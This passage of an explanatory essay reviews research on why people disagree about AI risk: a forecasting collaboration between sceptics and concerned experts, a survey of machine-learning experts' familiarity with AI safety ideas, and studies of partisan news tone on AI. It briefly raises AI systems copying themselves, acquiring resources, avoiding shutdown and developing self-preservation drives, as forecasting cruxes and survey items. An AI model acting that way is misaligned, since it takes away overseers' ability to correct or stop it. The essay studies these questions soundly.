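The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would have the real-world demonstration they wanted if a group did find this, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if none did.

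Even this question explained little of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, seemed to matter even less.

A sceptic who expects to learn little by 2030 may sound closed-minded, but low estimates leave hardly any room for large expected changes. If an event has a chance c of happening, a consistent forecaster's present estimate p must satisfy:

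p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Here p₁ is what the estimate would become if the event happened, and p₀ is what it would become if it didn't. Neither can be negative, so if a sceptic's estimate is 0.12%, the chance of a discovery that would raise it to 20% is at most 0.12/20, or 0.6%. A sceptic might therefore be willing to change their mind and still think it very unlikely that they will have to.

A person whose estimate is 25% can change it by much more. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question, in which such a person thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

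The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Much of the research that would reassure or alarm one group would therefore not sway the other. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information, but they don't rule out conformity.

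#### Why they still disagreed

Both groups expected AI to become extremely capable this century. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to change human life, and doubted that it would often develop goals that led to extinction or that society would fail to respond. The groups' forecasts over a thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%.

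Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a cleverer species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. People with either outlook can listen to the other side, but eight weeks of discussing AI is unlikely to change how much they trust theory in general.

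Lasting disagreement therefore isn't proof that people have failed to engage with each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes similar experiences in other fields, where researchers with rival theories worked together. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

Caplan suggested that a position is less likely to be correct if people who can explain it well still reject it. In this study, each side could explain the other's position and still rejected it, so his reasoning would count against both.

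Events may eventually show whose judgement was better. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, while the specialists expected it in 2030. Both dates were too late, the superforecasters' by more. In July 2026, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported perfect scores by systems from two Chinese companies. But the sceptics' low estimates of AI risk didn't rest mainly on AI being bad at maths, so this needn't change them much.

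The collaboration shows that sceptics and worried people can engage with each other, but not that they usually do. The researchers chose participants who were good at explaining themselves and willing to cooperate, paid them by the hour, and stepped in when discussions became combative. They didn't compare participants by party or ideology, so the results can't show whether left-wing or right-wing people are better at listening.

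### What sceptical experts know about AI safety

Most experts haven't spent 80 hours on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mainly academics who had published on machine learning, about their views on AI risk and their knowledge of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which understates the experts' knowledge.

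The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Experts who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence" were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity and agreement shared about 5% of their variation.

"Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

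These percentages come from very few people. About 25 respondents knew the term, so 15% of them is roughly four. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, who on average strongly disagreed with the statement. If all ten knew the term and none agreed, four of the other 15 would have agreed, or about 27%. In groups this small, that isn't clearly different from 41%. The contrast may therefore reflect the views of people who work on AI safety more than the effect of knowledge on everyone else.

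Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This may be right, since people can't weigh an argument they have never come across. But worry could also come before familiarity, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers than people who don't. Similarly, people who doubt astrology rarely know what a "trine" is, but few would accept that this explains their doubt.

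People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Of Field's respondents, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Since 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, at least 14% must have accepted the idea without really knowing its name.

Field also ran an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have made people more worried. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each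 text, and the reading took under five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The comments on the texts are a small sample of how experts reject arguments for AI risk. One commenter complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating past trends, because the same method applied to computer chips would predict impossibly small transistors. The second objection is a proper counterargument, regardless of how much the commenter knew about instrumental convergence.

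Few of the experts dismissed the whole subject. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. Both sides had gaps in their knowledge, as the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, though, and those with no interest in AI safety were probably less likely to reply. Like the forecasting study, the survey didn't compare people by their politics.

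### Negative coverage in liberal media

*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere of Virginia Tech, compared news outlets, rather than people, by political leaning. It analysed 7,840 articles published between May 2019 and May 2021 and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones.

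They took each outlet's political leaning from AllSides, a company that rates media bias, and collected articles containing "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". The liberal group included The New York Times and The Guardian, and the conservative group included The Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) explains how a computer program then scored each article's emotional tone:

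tone = % of words expressing positive emotion − % of words expressing negative emotion

The program converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a higher score is more positive.

A mediation analysis suggested that liberal outlets were more averse to AI because they were more concerned that it would magnify social biases, such as racial and gender bias. Dolan (2023) reports in *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* that worries about privacy and unemployment didn't explain the difference. Coverage of AI also became more negative after the death of George Floyd, a black man killed by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. The researchers think his death made journalists more alert to bias in AI. But the year after his death overlapped with most of the first year of the pandemic, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of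 the two.

Counting emotional words can also mismeasure attitudes to AI, because an article about racism will contain many negative words whatever its author thinks of AI. The liberal outlets' tone may therefore partly reflect their choice of subjects. The search term "algorithm" also picks up articles about things few people would call AI, possibly including the formula that lowered many British students' exam grades in August 2020.

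Negative coverage of AI often treats it as important rather than dismissing it. A journalist who warns that hiring software discriminates against women thinks the software matters, while an article calling AI a harmless fad could score as quite positive. The liberal outlets' results therefore don't support the essays' claim that the left dismisses AI, and the conservative outlets' friendlier tone doesn't show that they ignored its risks.

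Liberal readers don't seem to have adopted this pessimism at the time. In November 2021, six months after the last of these articles, Pew found Democrats less concerned about AI than Republicans. Yi and her colleagues suggested that differences in coverage might lead to differences in public opinion. Democrats did later become the more worried party, but only after several years in which much else had changed.

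The tone of coverage didn't drift further apart either. Paluch's master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), applied the same sort of word count to 14,752 American articles. Their tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, and the decline didn't differ significantly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

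*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets prioritise different AI risks and describe them in politicised language. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines the fears about AI on Fox News, including the one in its title. In Britain, right-leaning outlets emphasise economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasise ethics and discrimination, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

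People who rely on one kind of outlet may therefore hear little about what worries the other side, which would make it hard for them to state its case. But a list of topics doesn't show how fairly an outlet treats an argument when it reports one. To find that out, researchers would have to read the articles and record whether each writer states the opposing case accurately, gives a reason for rejecting it, or only asks who is paying for it.
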